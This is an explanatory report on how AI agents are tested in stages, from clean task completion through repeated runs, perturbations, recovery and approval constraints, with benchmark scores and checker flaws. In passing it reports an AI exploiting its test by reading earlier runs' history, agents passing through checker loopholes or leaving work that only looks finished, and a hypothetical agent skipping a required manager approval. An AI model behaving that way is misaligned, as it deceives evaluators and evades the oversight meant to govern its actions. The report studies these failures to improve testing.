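# Testing AI agents that operate software in stages, from task completion to robustness, recovery and constraints

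## What an agent test consists of, and what each stage changes

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result, and choosing again. Agents operate software in two main ways. A computer-use agent receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. A tool-using agent calls functions or services with structured arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Some agents do both. Developers and researchers usually begin by checking whether an agent finishes a set of tasks in software that behaves as expected. In staged testing, testers also repeat those tasks, rearrange the data, interrupt the agent, change the facts while it works, break its tools, or limit what it may do.

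### The loop and the parts of a test

Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop of many turns. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, treats that loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the computer is in a state sₜ, which includes its files, windows and settings. The agent gets an observation oₜ, usually a screenshot, sometimes with a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen. It then produces an action aₜ, such as a click at (300, 540). The action moves the computer to a new state sₜ₊₁, from which the agent gets its next observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs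 out of steps (15 in the original experiments).

Partial observability matters because the screenshot can differ from the actual state. A refund can exist in the database while the page still shows the order as unpaid, and a page can keep showing a limit that someone has since changed. Several of the later stages test the agent by widening the gap between the screen and the state.

For a tool-using agent, the same loop runs over a database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk where the agent can read or change records only through function calls. For example, the call for returning items from a delivered order takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent receives a written policy on what the shop allows.

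The task in an agent test consists of an instruction and a criterion for success. The starting state is the data, windows and settings present when the agent begins. Xie and colleagues set it up by restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, and then loading files and opening programs. They tried to reproduce work in progress, because people often ask for help halfway through something. The virtual machine also serves as the sandbox, an isolated environment where a wrong click does no damage outside.

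The harness is the software that gives the model its observations and tools and carries out its actions. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and the same model can do better or worse in another harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this harness from the evaluation harness, which launches the tests, records them and adds up the scores.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). Each run needs a fresh copy of the starting state. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of changes from earlier runs.

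The last part of an agent test is the checker, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. A good checker looks at the state the agent left, since an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. In τ-bench, the checker compares the final database with the one correct database and searches the agent's replies for the facts the customer needed. It scores each check 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores, so failing either check gives zero. Yao and colleagues noted that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Checkers can also fail a run that served the customer well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, failed a task as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected answer.

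### One refund, seven stages

An invented example shows what each stage does. A customer paid a small shop $84 for a lamp that arrived cracked. The agent, working in the shop's back-office software, is instructed to refund the damaged lamp in order 4817, up to the shop's current limit. The policy page sets that limit at $100. The correct final state is a single refund of $84 on order 4817, with no other record altered. A computer-use agent clicks through the order list, the policy page and the refund form. A tool-using agent calls separate functions to read the order, read the policy and issue the refund. The same checker can grade both agents because it reads the database.

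In the clean condition, everything behaves as the task's author expected. A perturbation is any deliberate change the tester makes to the starting state, the request, the interface, a tool's response or the facts of the task.

| Stage | What the tester changes | What stays fixed | Correct behaviour now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected page | Nothing | Everything | Refund $84 on order 4817, once |
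| The same page five times | The number of runs | Task, starting state, model, harness, checker | Refund $84, once, in each of the five runs |
| A different order list | The starting state: the list has a new sort order, and the customer has a second order, 4790, for an undamaged lamp | Instruction, limit, tools, correct refund | Find order 4817 and refund $84; leave 4790 alone |
| A pop-up | A stock notice covers the refund button during the run | Order, limit, correct refund | Close the notice and refund $84 |
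| A refund limit revised midway | The limit drops from $100 to $60 after the agent has read it | Instruction, order, tools | Refund $60 |
| A refund tool that times out | The first refund request gets no answer | Order, limit, correct refund | Look up whether the refund went through; retry only if it did not; if the tool stays down, stop and report that |
| An approval rule | A manager must approve any refund above $50 before the agent issues it | Order, limit, tools, amount | Request approval, wait for it, then refund $84; without approval, issue nothing |

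Repetition means running the same task again without any perturbation. Results can differ between runs because language models sample their outputs and may take a different path each time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent that succeeds once may fail on a repeat, even with the task and the model unchanged. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. An agent that refunds the lamp correctly in four runs out of five gets credit for the task under pass@5 but not under pass^5.

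The pop-up is a disturbance, a perturbation during a run that leaves the correct final result unchanged. The revised limit is a change of facts, a perturbation during a run that alters the correct result. The two can look much alike to the agent because it caused neither, but it should still pay the same refund after the pop-up and a different amount after the revised limit.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the revised limit. The agent approves insurance claims, and the correct payment is the smaller of the claim minus the deductible and the policy limit in force at the moment of approval. The lamp has no deductible, so the correct payment is min(84, 60) = 60. *EnvOS* requires the software to show the agent the old limit before changing it. If the limit changes before the agent opens the policy page, the agent never has outdated information, so the run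 can't test whether it would have noticed. The paper also uses a scripted solution to check in advance that the task can still be solved after the change.

The timeout tests recovery, which means getting from an error or a blocked path back to a state from which the agent can finish the task, or stopping properly if no such state exists. When the refund tool doesn't respond, the request may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the confirmation got lost. A tester should build both versions, because an agent that always retries will pass the first and pay the customer twice in the second. The timeout is also a disturbance, since the customer is still owed $84, but it gets its own stage because the tester wants to see how the agent recovers. Recovery tests can also begin after something has already gone wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents resume from states taken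 from their own failed runs, with the record of earlier steps but no warning that anything is wrong. The equivalent here would be to start the agent at a half-completed refund form with order 4790 already filled in.

The approval rule is a constraint, a limit on how the agent may do the task. Testers score whether the agent followed it separately from whether the agent completed the task. An agent that skips the manager leaves the same $84 refund in the refunds table as one that asked. A checker that reads only that table passes both, a weakness Yao and colleagues described in their own benchmark. To tell the two apart, testers need a record of the run, or at least of when the manager gave approval.

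Researchers group these stages differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, class tool failures, altered data formats and reworded requests as robustness, repeat runs as consistency, and broken rules as safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for systems that act on an external environment. The "what stays fixed" column matters more than the labels, because keeping those things fixed makes a comparison possible. Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks in the clean condition and again under a perturbation, then divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks when nothing goes wrong and 60% when tools fail would score 0.75. If the second run used different tasks, it would be unclear how much of the drop came from the failing tools.

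Benchmarks built only for single clean runs do not always allow this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Rabanser's group, recommends choosing benchmarks that support repeated runs, systematic perturbations and explicit constraints. The comment responds to a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations from NIST, the US standards institute.

### Harsher conditions and harder tasks

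Moving to a later stage is different from making the task harder. Refunding three lamps across two orders, one of which was partly paid for with a gift card, takes more steps and more arithmetic than refunding one lamp, even if the back office works perfectly. Difficulty tiers, such as those in the computer-use benchmark UI-CUBE, change the task in this way. A pop-up leaves the task unchanged but adds an obstacle to the interface. If an agent fails the three-lamp task in the clean condition, it probably lacks some skill the task needs. If it reliably refunds one lamp in the clean condition but fails once the pop-up appears, the pop-up is the likely cause.

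*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) varies both task difficulty and operating conditions in a small grid game. A language model sees only the cells around it and must collect three key fragments, then leave through a door. Larger grids make the task harder, while misread cells, failed moves and sudden relocations make the conditions harsher. With all of these stressors active, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 48% on a 6×6 grid to 26% on a 10×10 grid. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 50% on the 6×6 grid to 28% on the 8×8 grid, then rose to 38% on the 10×10 grid. With 50 games per size, a ten-point swing may well be chance. Both models date from late 2025 and have newer successors, so the design is of more lasting interest than the scores. Separate experiments tested each stressor alone, but with only five games per setting, they could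 have detected only large effects.

Even in this design, the separation is incomplete. The game's rules shifted every 25 steps, so a model that needed more steps on a larger grid also encountered more shifts. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give this added exposure as a reason that small differences in adaptation can decide the longer games. Similarly, if pop-ups arrive on a timer in office software, an agent will encounter more of them in the three-lamp task than in the one-lamp task. A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of disturbances per run and comparing every disturbed run with clean runs of the same task.

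### Origins in software testing

Most of these stages resemble older kinds of tests. The expected page tests normal use, like a unit test that checks whether a small piece of code gives the right answer to an ordinary input. The pop-up and the timeout come from fault injection, in which engineers break something on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Hardware engineers apply abnormal voltages and temperatures, while software engineers force errors to test the error-handling code, which rarely runs otherwise.

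Netflix applied the practice to its live service. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) describes a method in which engineers choose a measurement of the system's normal steady behaviour, predict how the system will respond to a disruption, then cause the disruption and observe the result. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, 2019) describes the platform Netflix built to generate and run such experiments automatically. Agent testers use the same logic, with the success rate in the clean condition as the steady behaviour, but normally work in a sandbox.

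*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced tests in which the answer should stay the same or change in a known way. Programmers tend to set a test aside once the program passes it, but Chen and colleagues proposed using it to make new ones. In one of their examples, a faulty search program correctly reports that 25 is at position 6 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It fails when searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, because the fault makes it skip part of the list. The method also helps when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the shortest route through a large network is hard to verify, but if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination must give the same distance.

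Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software. Alongside simple tests of basic function, they defined invariance tests, where a change to the input should not change the output, and directional expectation tests, where the output should change in a known direction. Swapping one place name for another should not alter whether a tweet about an airline is classified as positive, yet it changed the classification by one commercial system of the time in 20.8% of cases. The rearranged order list and the pop-up are invariance tests, and the revised refund limit is a directional one. A tester needs both kinds, because an agent that never rereads a page can do well on the first two tests but will then pay out $84 when the limit is $60.

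Researchers have since applied the method to large language models and to agents, the latter in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026). *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a collection of 191 such relations between inputs and outputs, and about 560,000 tests of 36 of them on three models that are now old, including GPT-4. It also describes a difficulty that applies to testing agents. A programmer can trace an ordinary program's failure to a place in the code, fix it and run the test again, but the cause of a model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters, learned from data the tester has never seen.

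## Completing a task in the expected environment

In the first stage, the agent works in the clean condition and refunds the lamp. Testers compare later results with the result from this stage, so a fault in the task or its checker also affects those comparisons.

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark that covers desktop computers, phones and the web, define completion by the final state alone. They write the score of a run τ as

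R(τ) = g(s_T)

where s_T is the state of the software when the run ends and g is the checker for that task. For the lamp, g gives 1 if the correct refund is the only change in the database, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's route to that state does not affect the result. OSWorld works the same way, and Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed its tasks, points out that an agent is not penalized for reaching the target through unintended steps. However, how well this definition works depends on what g checks. If g reads only the refunds table, an agent that issues the refund but also deletes the customer's address still counts as having completed the task.

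Checking the final state catches work that only looks finished. Shen and colleagues found that some agents left the screen looking correct but hadn't saved the change. In a mock banking app, one agent submitted the same transfer twice.

### How checkers go wrong

Reading the final state is usually the most dependable way to check a run, but someone has to decide which facts to read and how closely they must match. In one OSWorld task, the agent starts with a spreadsheet zoomed to 260% and must zoom out a little. The checker tests only whether the zoom level fell, so an agent could pass by shrinking the sheet to an impractical 10%, as Epoch AI found. In another task, the agent must find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The checker also requires a time of noon on both days, which isn't in the instruction, so a reasonable search at another hour fails.

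Text matching compares an answer or a file with an expected string. It takes few resources and works when there is only one way to write the answer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), an account of repairs to OSWorld by the group that maintains it, reports that the checker rejected spreadsheet formulas that did the same job as the expected formula but looked different.

A language model acting as judge can accept different wordings of a correct answer, but it can also accept a wrong answer. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, an older benchmark of web tasks. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53.

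*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to *OSWorld* with much longer tasks, uses model judges only for checks that a program can't make, such as whether an email suits its context. Each judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions. It is first tested on final states labelled either as correct or as wrong but easily mistaken for correct. Judges account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

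The choice of judge model also matters. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran OSWorld 2.0 with Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge. A judge with the same weaknesses as the agent may miss the agent's mistakes, although here these misses would affect only a small part of the score.

Long tasks create another problem for pass-or-fail scoring. An agent that does nothing gets the same zero as one that completes an expense claim except for a single field. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and gives two scores. If cⱼ is 1 when the final state satisfies checkpoint j and 0 when it does not, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1, then for one task

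partial score = Σ wⱼcⱼ

full completion = Π cⱼ

The partial score adds up the credit for the checkpoints, while full completion multiplies the checkpoints together, so one miss gives zero. The benchmark averages each score over all tasks. The two averages can differ widely even for an agent that does most things well. If an agent had a 95% chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would average 95%, but it would finish the whole task only about 25% of the time.

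Partial credit can give a useless result a high score. In a travel-booking task, Shen and colleagues saw an agent make five confirmed bookings, one of them a duplicate, and leave out a booking the user needed. Their checker failed the run, but a scheme with one checkpoint per booking would have given it most of the credit.

A change can also raise one of the two scores without raising the other. OSWorld 2.0 reports that Claude Opus 4.7's full completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2% when it could send several actions at once, but its partial score stayed at about 49%. A tester who reported only the partial score would have concluded that the change made no difference.

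It is hard to tell from either score why an agent failed. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites that record each meaningful step, such as opening a product page, while the agent works on the screen. Three small agents completed between 34% and 37% of the tasks. UI-TARS-1.5 found the right item in 49.2% of runs, compared with 43.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5. After finding the item, however, it finished the task less often (73.9% against 78.6%). A developer would need to train the two agents differently, but could not tell this from their nearly equal completion rates.

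### What makes a task valid

A task belongs in the first stage only if the agent can solve it from the starting state, the work is not already done, the instruction has only one reasonable reading (or the checker accepts every reasonable reading), and the expected answer is right.

Testers can verify much of a task's setup, including its checker, before any agent runs. The checker should reject the untouched starting state, accept the state left by a known solution, and reject the states left by plausible mistakes. Shen and colleagues run a reference solution for every task and then test the checker on failed attempts. Chung and colleagues generate the contents of each website so that exactly one item fits the instruction.

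An OSWorld task broke one of these rules by requiring the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was already unavailable. XLANG Lab notes that it was unclear whether an agent should count this as success or report the task as impossible. If the test checks only whether Bluetooth is off, an agent that does nothing passes.

Deliberately impossible tasks are the one exception to the rule about untouched starting states. They make up about 8% of OSWorld's tasks, and the agent is supposed to say that they are impossible. The checker has to look for that declaration because the correct final state is the same as the starting state. An agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8%, roughly two-thirds of the best agent's score in 2024.

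Some of those tasks marked as impossible could in fact be done. For example, XLANG Lab had marked customising the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible because the built-in options were insufficient. Agents found extensions that could do it, but the checker counted their solutions as failures.

Other tasks became impossible later because the websites they relied on changed. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, according to Epoch AI. The connection-testing site speedtest.net removed the export button that one task required, and a car rental site began requiring visitors to prove they were human.

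Ambiguity is harder to measure. One OSWorld instruction asks the agent to align the first textbox on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the "first textbox" belongs to a group of boxes. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task was too ambiguous to be fair, while the other correctly guessed the intended reading. An agent that chooses the other reasonable reading fails even if it can operate the presentation software well.

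Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One task involves calculating a price from a table after filling the empty cells with the average. The answer key gives 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. The group estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks contain errors serious enough to invalidate them, which it considers typical for AI benchmarks. Cristescu and colleagues cite audits of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, which found that incomplete tests had inflated performance estimates by up to 100% and changed the order of entire leaderboards.

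More checking helps, but it takes a lot of work. OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it in April 2024. Outside users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, and a team of about ten people needed roughly two months to fix them.

As part of the checks for OSWorld 2.0, two people independently complete each task, and then several strong agents do trial runs. The team reads those runs for loopholes. In one example, a task requires the shortest walking route but the checker tests only the stops along the way, so an agent could get credit for a driving route.

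### What an OSWorld score covers

Xie and colleagues gave each of OSWorld's 369 tasks its own setup and scoring script. Most testers now use 361 of them, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account. In the original experiments, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, appeared in July 2025. XLANG Lab mostly changed the scoring scripts and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable. Some scripts now accept several correct solutions or ignore harmless differences in formatting. The best system at the time scored 60.76%. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had since changed about another 10% of the instructions, so part of any later rise in scores may come from easier or clearer tasks.

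Scores have risen substantially since then. In June 2026, R&D World (2026), drawing on the companies' own documents, listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialised agent system from Intelligence-Indeed at 90.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

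These scores are well above the human score, but they do not show that agents are better than a practised user. The human testers were college students, some of whom probably had to learn unfamiliar programs, such as the image editor GIMP, as they went. They also worked on the original tasks, which contained errors that the maintainers later fixed.

Differences between the top models also mean little. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, about nine of the 361 tasks behind Fable 5. If 10% of the tasks are still invalid, that is about 36 tasks, more than the gap between the two models. Fable 5's score also comes from a single run of each task, so it doesn't measure whether the model would succeed every time, which is what pass^k measures.

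The tasks are mostly short. The median task takes a person about two minutes and needs six actions, counting clicks, keystrokes and text entries. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. One typical task is to fill the background layer of an open picture with green.

Many tasks do not require much use of the screen either. Epoch AI judged that an agent could complete about 15% of them by typing commands in a terminal, and another 30% by replacing much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a few lines of code instead of selecting them one by one. This is a good way to do the job, but a higher OSWorld score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of the mouse. Because each task starts from the same snapshot, a script that replays recorded actions could also pass some of them,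 which is one reason to vary the starting state.

### Longer tasks and more platforms

OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, but the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, collects receipts from email, matches them to bank charges, finds the employee's details in an old report and submits the claim through an outdated web portal. The designers host 31 websites themselves so that the pages do not change between runs.

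In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of these tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Opus 4.8 had scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified, so success on short tasks had carried over poorly to long ones. No model in the designers' comparison completed any of the tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. Running Opus 4.8 on the benchmark cost about $72 per task, or nearly $8,000 for one pass through all 108.

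Length is only one reason for the low scores. In ten of the tasks the facts change while the agent works, in six the screen keeps moving, and in six the agent has to ask the user something. Because OSWorld 2.0 mixes harder tasks with harsher conditions, its overall score does not measure the first stage alone. A tester who wants a first-stage score would have to exclude those tasks.

Newer models do much better, though it is hard to say by how much. The table gives scores from the original paper, from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of 5 December 2026, and from a list by Steel that records how each company ran its tests.

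| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who reported it, and how they ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's designers, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, same listed settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.6% | Anthropic, average of five runs |
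| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset of tasks, September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice on Snorkel AI's leaderboard with the same listed settings, but its two full-completion rates differ by 13 percentage points, with no explanation on the leaderboard. With so much variation for one model, the order of the others is not reliable. The rise since June is larger than this uncertainty, since even Opus 5's lower result is well above that of Opus 4.8. However, Steel warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading.

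*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes tasks longer by chaining subgoals that depend on each other, 9.2 per task on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, about eight points below its OSWorld score. The model sometimes completed every subgoal and still spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions, which a check of the final state would not detect.

OS-Omni, from November 2026, tests breadth with 48 tasks on each of six platforms, plus 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. People needed 67.5 steps per task on average, compared with 15 in OSWorld. They took only about 200 seconds per task, however, which is far closer to the time needed for tasks in the original OSWorld than in OSWorld 2.0. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by people and by the three best models.

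| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |

All three models beat people on Linux but fell far behind them on Apple's systems, so a company that wants an agent for iPhones can learn little from a Linux score. One possible reason for the difference is that OSWorld runs on Linux, which has given developers more incentive to train their models there.

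Which model ranks first depends on how the scores are averaged. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 68.5% to 66.1% if each row of the table counts equally, but this gives the 12 combined workflows as much weight as the 48 tasks on each platform. If each task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra leads with 201 tasks solved to Claude Opus 5.5's 200.

Shen and colleagues list losing track of information among the most common kinds of failure. Their harness may have contributed, because by default it showed the model only the current screen and the three most recent steps, in tasks that took people more than 60 steps. The same models might have failed this way less often with a harness that kept notes or a longer history.

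### Does a gap between easy and hard tasks show an architectural limit?

UI-CUBE, a benchmark by Cristescu and colleagues at the automation software company UiPath, has 226 tasks in two tiers. Each of the 136 simple tasks involves one kind of control, such as a date picker or a sortable table. The 90 complex tasks include copying data from spreadsheets into forms and working in imitations of business programs such as Salesforce and SAP. In November 2025, five models completed 67–85% of the simple tasks but only 9–19% of the complex ones.

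The paper attributes this drop to fundamental limits in how the agents' architecture handles memory, planning and coordination, and argues that better training or prompting would not remove them. If that were right, new models would do little to improve performance on complex work until someone redesigned the agents.

Human testers who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones, so part of the agents' drop between tiers comes from unfamiliar software and demanding tasks. These factors do not explain all of it, because the agents went from 68–87% of the human score on the simple tier to 15–32% on the complex one.

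Ordinary errors that add up over a long task could account for much of the rest. An agent that gets each interaction right 85% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a chain of ten about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). If training raised its accuracy to 97%, it would complete the chain about 74% of the time. This model is rough, because real interactions vary in difficulty and agents do correct some mistakes. But it produces a steep drop between tiers without any architectural limit, and under it, modest improvements in each interaction would remove most of the drop.

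Cristescu and colleagues also point to WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks on which people scored 93.9%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 42.7% of the single tasks, 3% of the workflows that combined several, and none of those that required it to look up the procedure. These results are better evidence than UI-CUBE's own human scores, because people could clearly manage the tasks. But they also fit the simpler explanation, because a model that succeeds 42.7% of the time would complete four such tasks in a row about 3% of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the architecture while keeping the training the same, or the reverse.

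Progress since November 2025 also counts against the claim. Full completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 20.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 to at least 31.4% with Claude Opus 5. OS-Omni's combined workflows require the agent to edit a file on a phone, move it to a desktop computer, build a document there and send results back. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human score of 83.3% on these, but there are only 12 workflows, so each one is worth more than eight points.

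Neither benchmark uses UI-CUBE's tasks, and outsiders do not know how much these models' architectures changed between versions. The weaknesses Cristescu and colleagues described were real, and in mid-2026 *OSWorld 2.0* still found agents losing track of constraints and hidden information. But the scores give little reason to think that training cannot reduce these weaknesses.

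## Repeating the same task under the same conditions

One successful run shows that an agent can refund the lamp, but not how often it will. In the second stage, the tester repeats the task with nothing changed to measure repeatability, the degree to which the results agree. Robustness is how well the agent copes when something changes. If a tester rewords the request between runs and the results differ, the cause could be the new wording or the agent's ordinary variation.

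Keeping everything fixed takes some effort, especially when a task depends on live data. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tool-using tasks, replaying tool responses recorded in advance so that every run used the same data. A task counted as solved only if all three runs succeeded. The best model solved 51% of the tasks, and the strongest models scored 7–8 points higher when a single run was enough. Some of that gap may come from the replay itself. A call with no match in the recording returned an error, so an agent could fail by taking a valid but unrecorded route.

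### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

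Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with exactly the same result, and traces most of the variation between runs to batching. A service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the software adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. A tester's result can therefore depend on how busy the service is. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times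 at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that gave the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, which can appear even when a service handles one request at a time. To save work, services often reuse stored calculations when a prompt begins with text they have already processed, and this can change the arithmetic. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software serving the model changed. Testers comparing repeated runs should therefore use the same provider and settings throughout.

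Providers could remove much of this variation, but doing so can slow their systems. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required identical results slowed its whole batch and cut output per second by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why developers mostly reserve such methods for debugging.

Small differences matter more for agents than for chatbots, because each action determines what the agent sees next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation of the score was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, so a reported improvement of two or three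 points may be due to chance.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, gives a more extreme example. An agent scored zero in one run of a task, but in another it completed the stage in ERPNext, a business management program, before it stalled. Results varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent had more decisions to make.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated OSWorld tasks and found that repeatability depended not only on the model's random choices but also on how clearly the task was specified and how much the agent's strategy varied. Given OSWorld's ambiguous textbox instruction, for example, an agent might follow one reading in one run and the other in the next, and pass only once. A clearer instruction, or an agent that can ask the user, would help more here than a lower temperature.

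### Pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of its n runs of a task. For any k up to n, testers estimate the two measures as

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a runs, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Among all possible sets of k runs, pass@k is the fraction with at least one success, and pass^k is the fraction with no failures.

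The agent refunds the lamp correctly in four of its five runs, which form ten pairs. Six of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for this task is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

Pass@k is appropriate when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, and when failed attempts do no harm. For example, a programmer can ask for five versions of a bug fix, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service in *τ-bench*, is appropriate when every run takes effect, as when an agent issues refunds. Increasing k can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so a score means little unless the tester states k. Neither measure shows that an agent can adapt, since a script that replays recorded clicks could score 100% on both.

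An agent's score can stay nearly the same from run to run while the set of tasks it solves changes. *SWE-agent* (2024) ran an agent based on GPT-4, now an old model, six times on 300 programming tasks. Its score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, or about 54 tasks per run, but it solved 98 different tasks across the six runs.

### How success is spread over tasks

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of score for agents that operate a Mac. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, in OpenClaw, a harness that lets the model run commands and use ready-made skills as well as the screen. It scored 73.7% on a single attempt, 85.2% when at least one of four attempts had to succeed, and 58.6% when all four had to. These scores can be compared because they come from the same model, harness and default temperature.

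If the agent had the same 73.7% chance of success on every task, and each attempt were independent, pass@4 would be 1 − 0.263⁴, or 99.5%, and pass^4 would be 0.737⁴, or 29.5%. The agent would solve almost every task at least once but fewer than a third of them in all four attempts. The actual figures are much closer together, which means that the agent nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

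The table splits the tasks by result. "Mixed" is the share with at least one success and one failure, which is pass@4 minus pass^4.

| Model and harness | One attempt | Always solved | Mixed | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 73.7% | 58.6% | 26.6% | 14.8% |
| Same 73.7% chance on every task (calculated) | 73.7% | 29.5% | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.7% | 38.5% | 44.3% | 17.2% |
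| Claude Opus 4.6, screen only | 39.2% | 28.4% | 20.1% | 51.5% |
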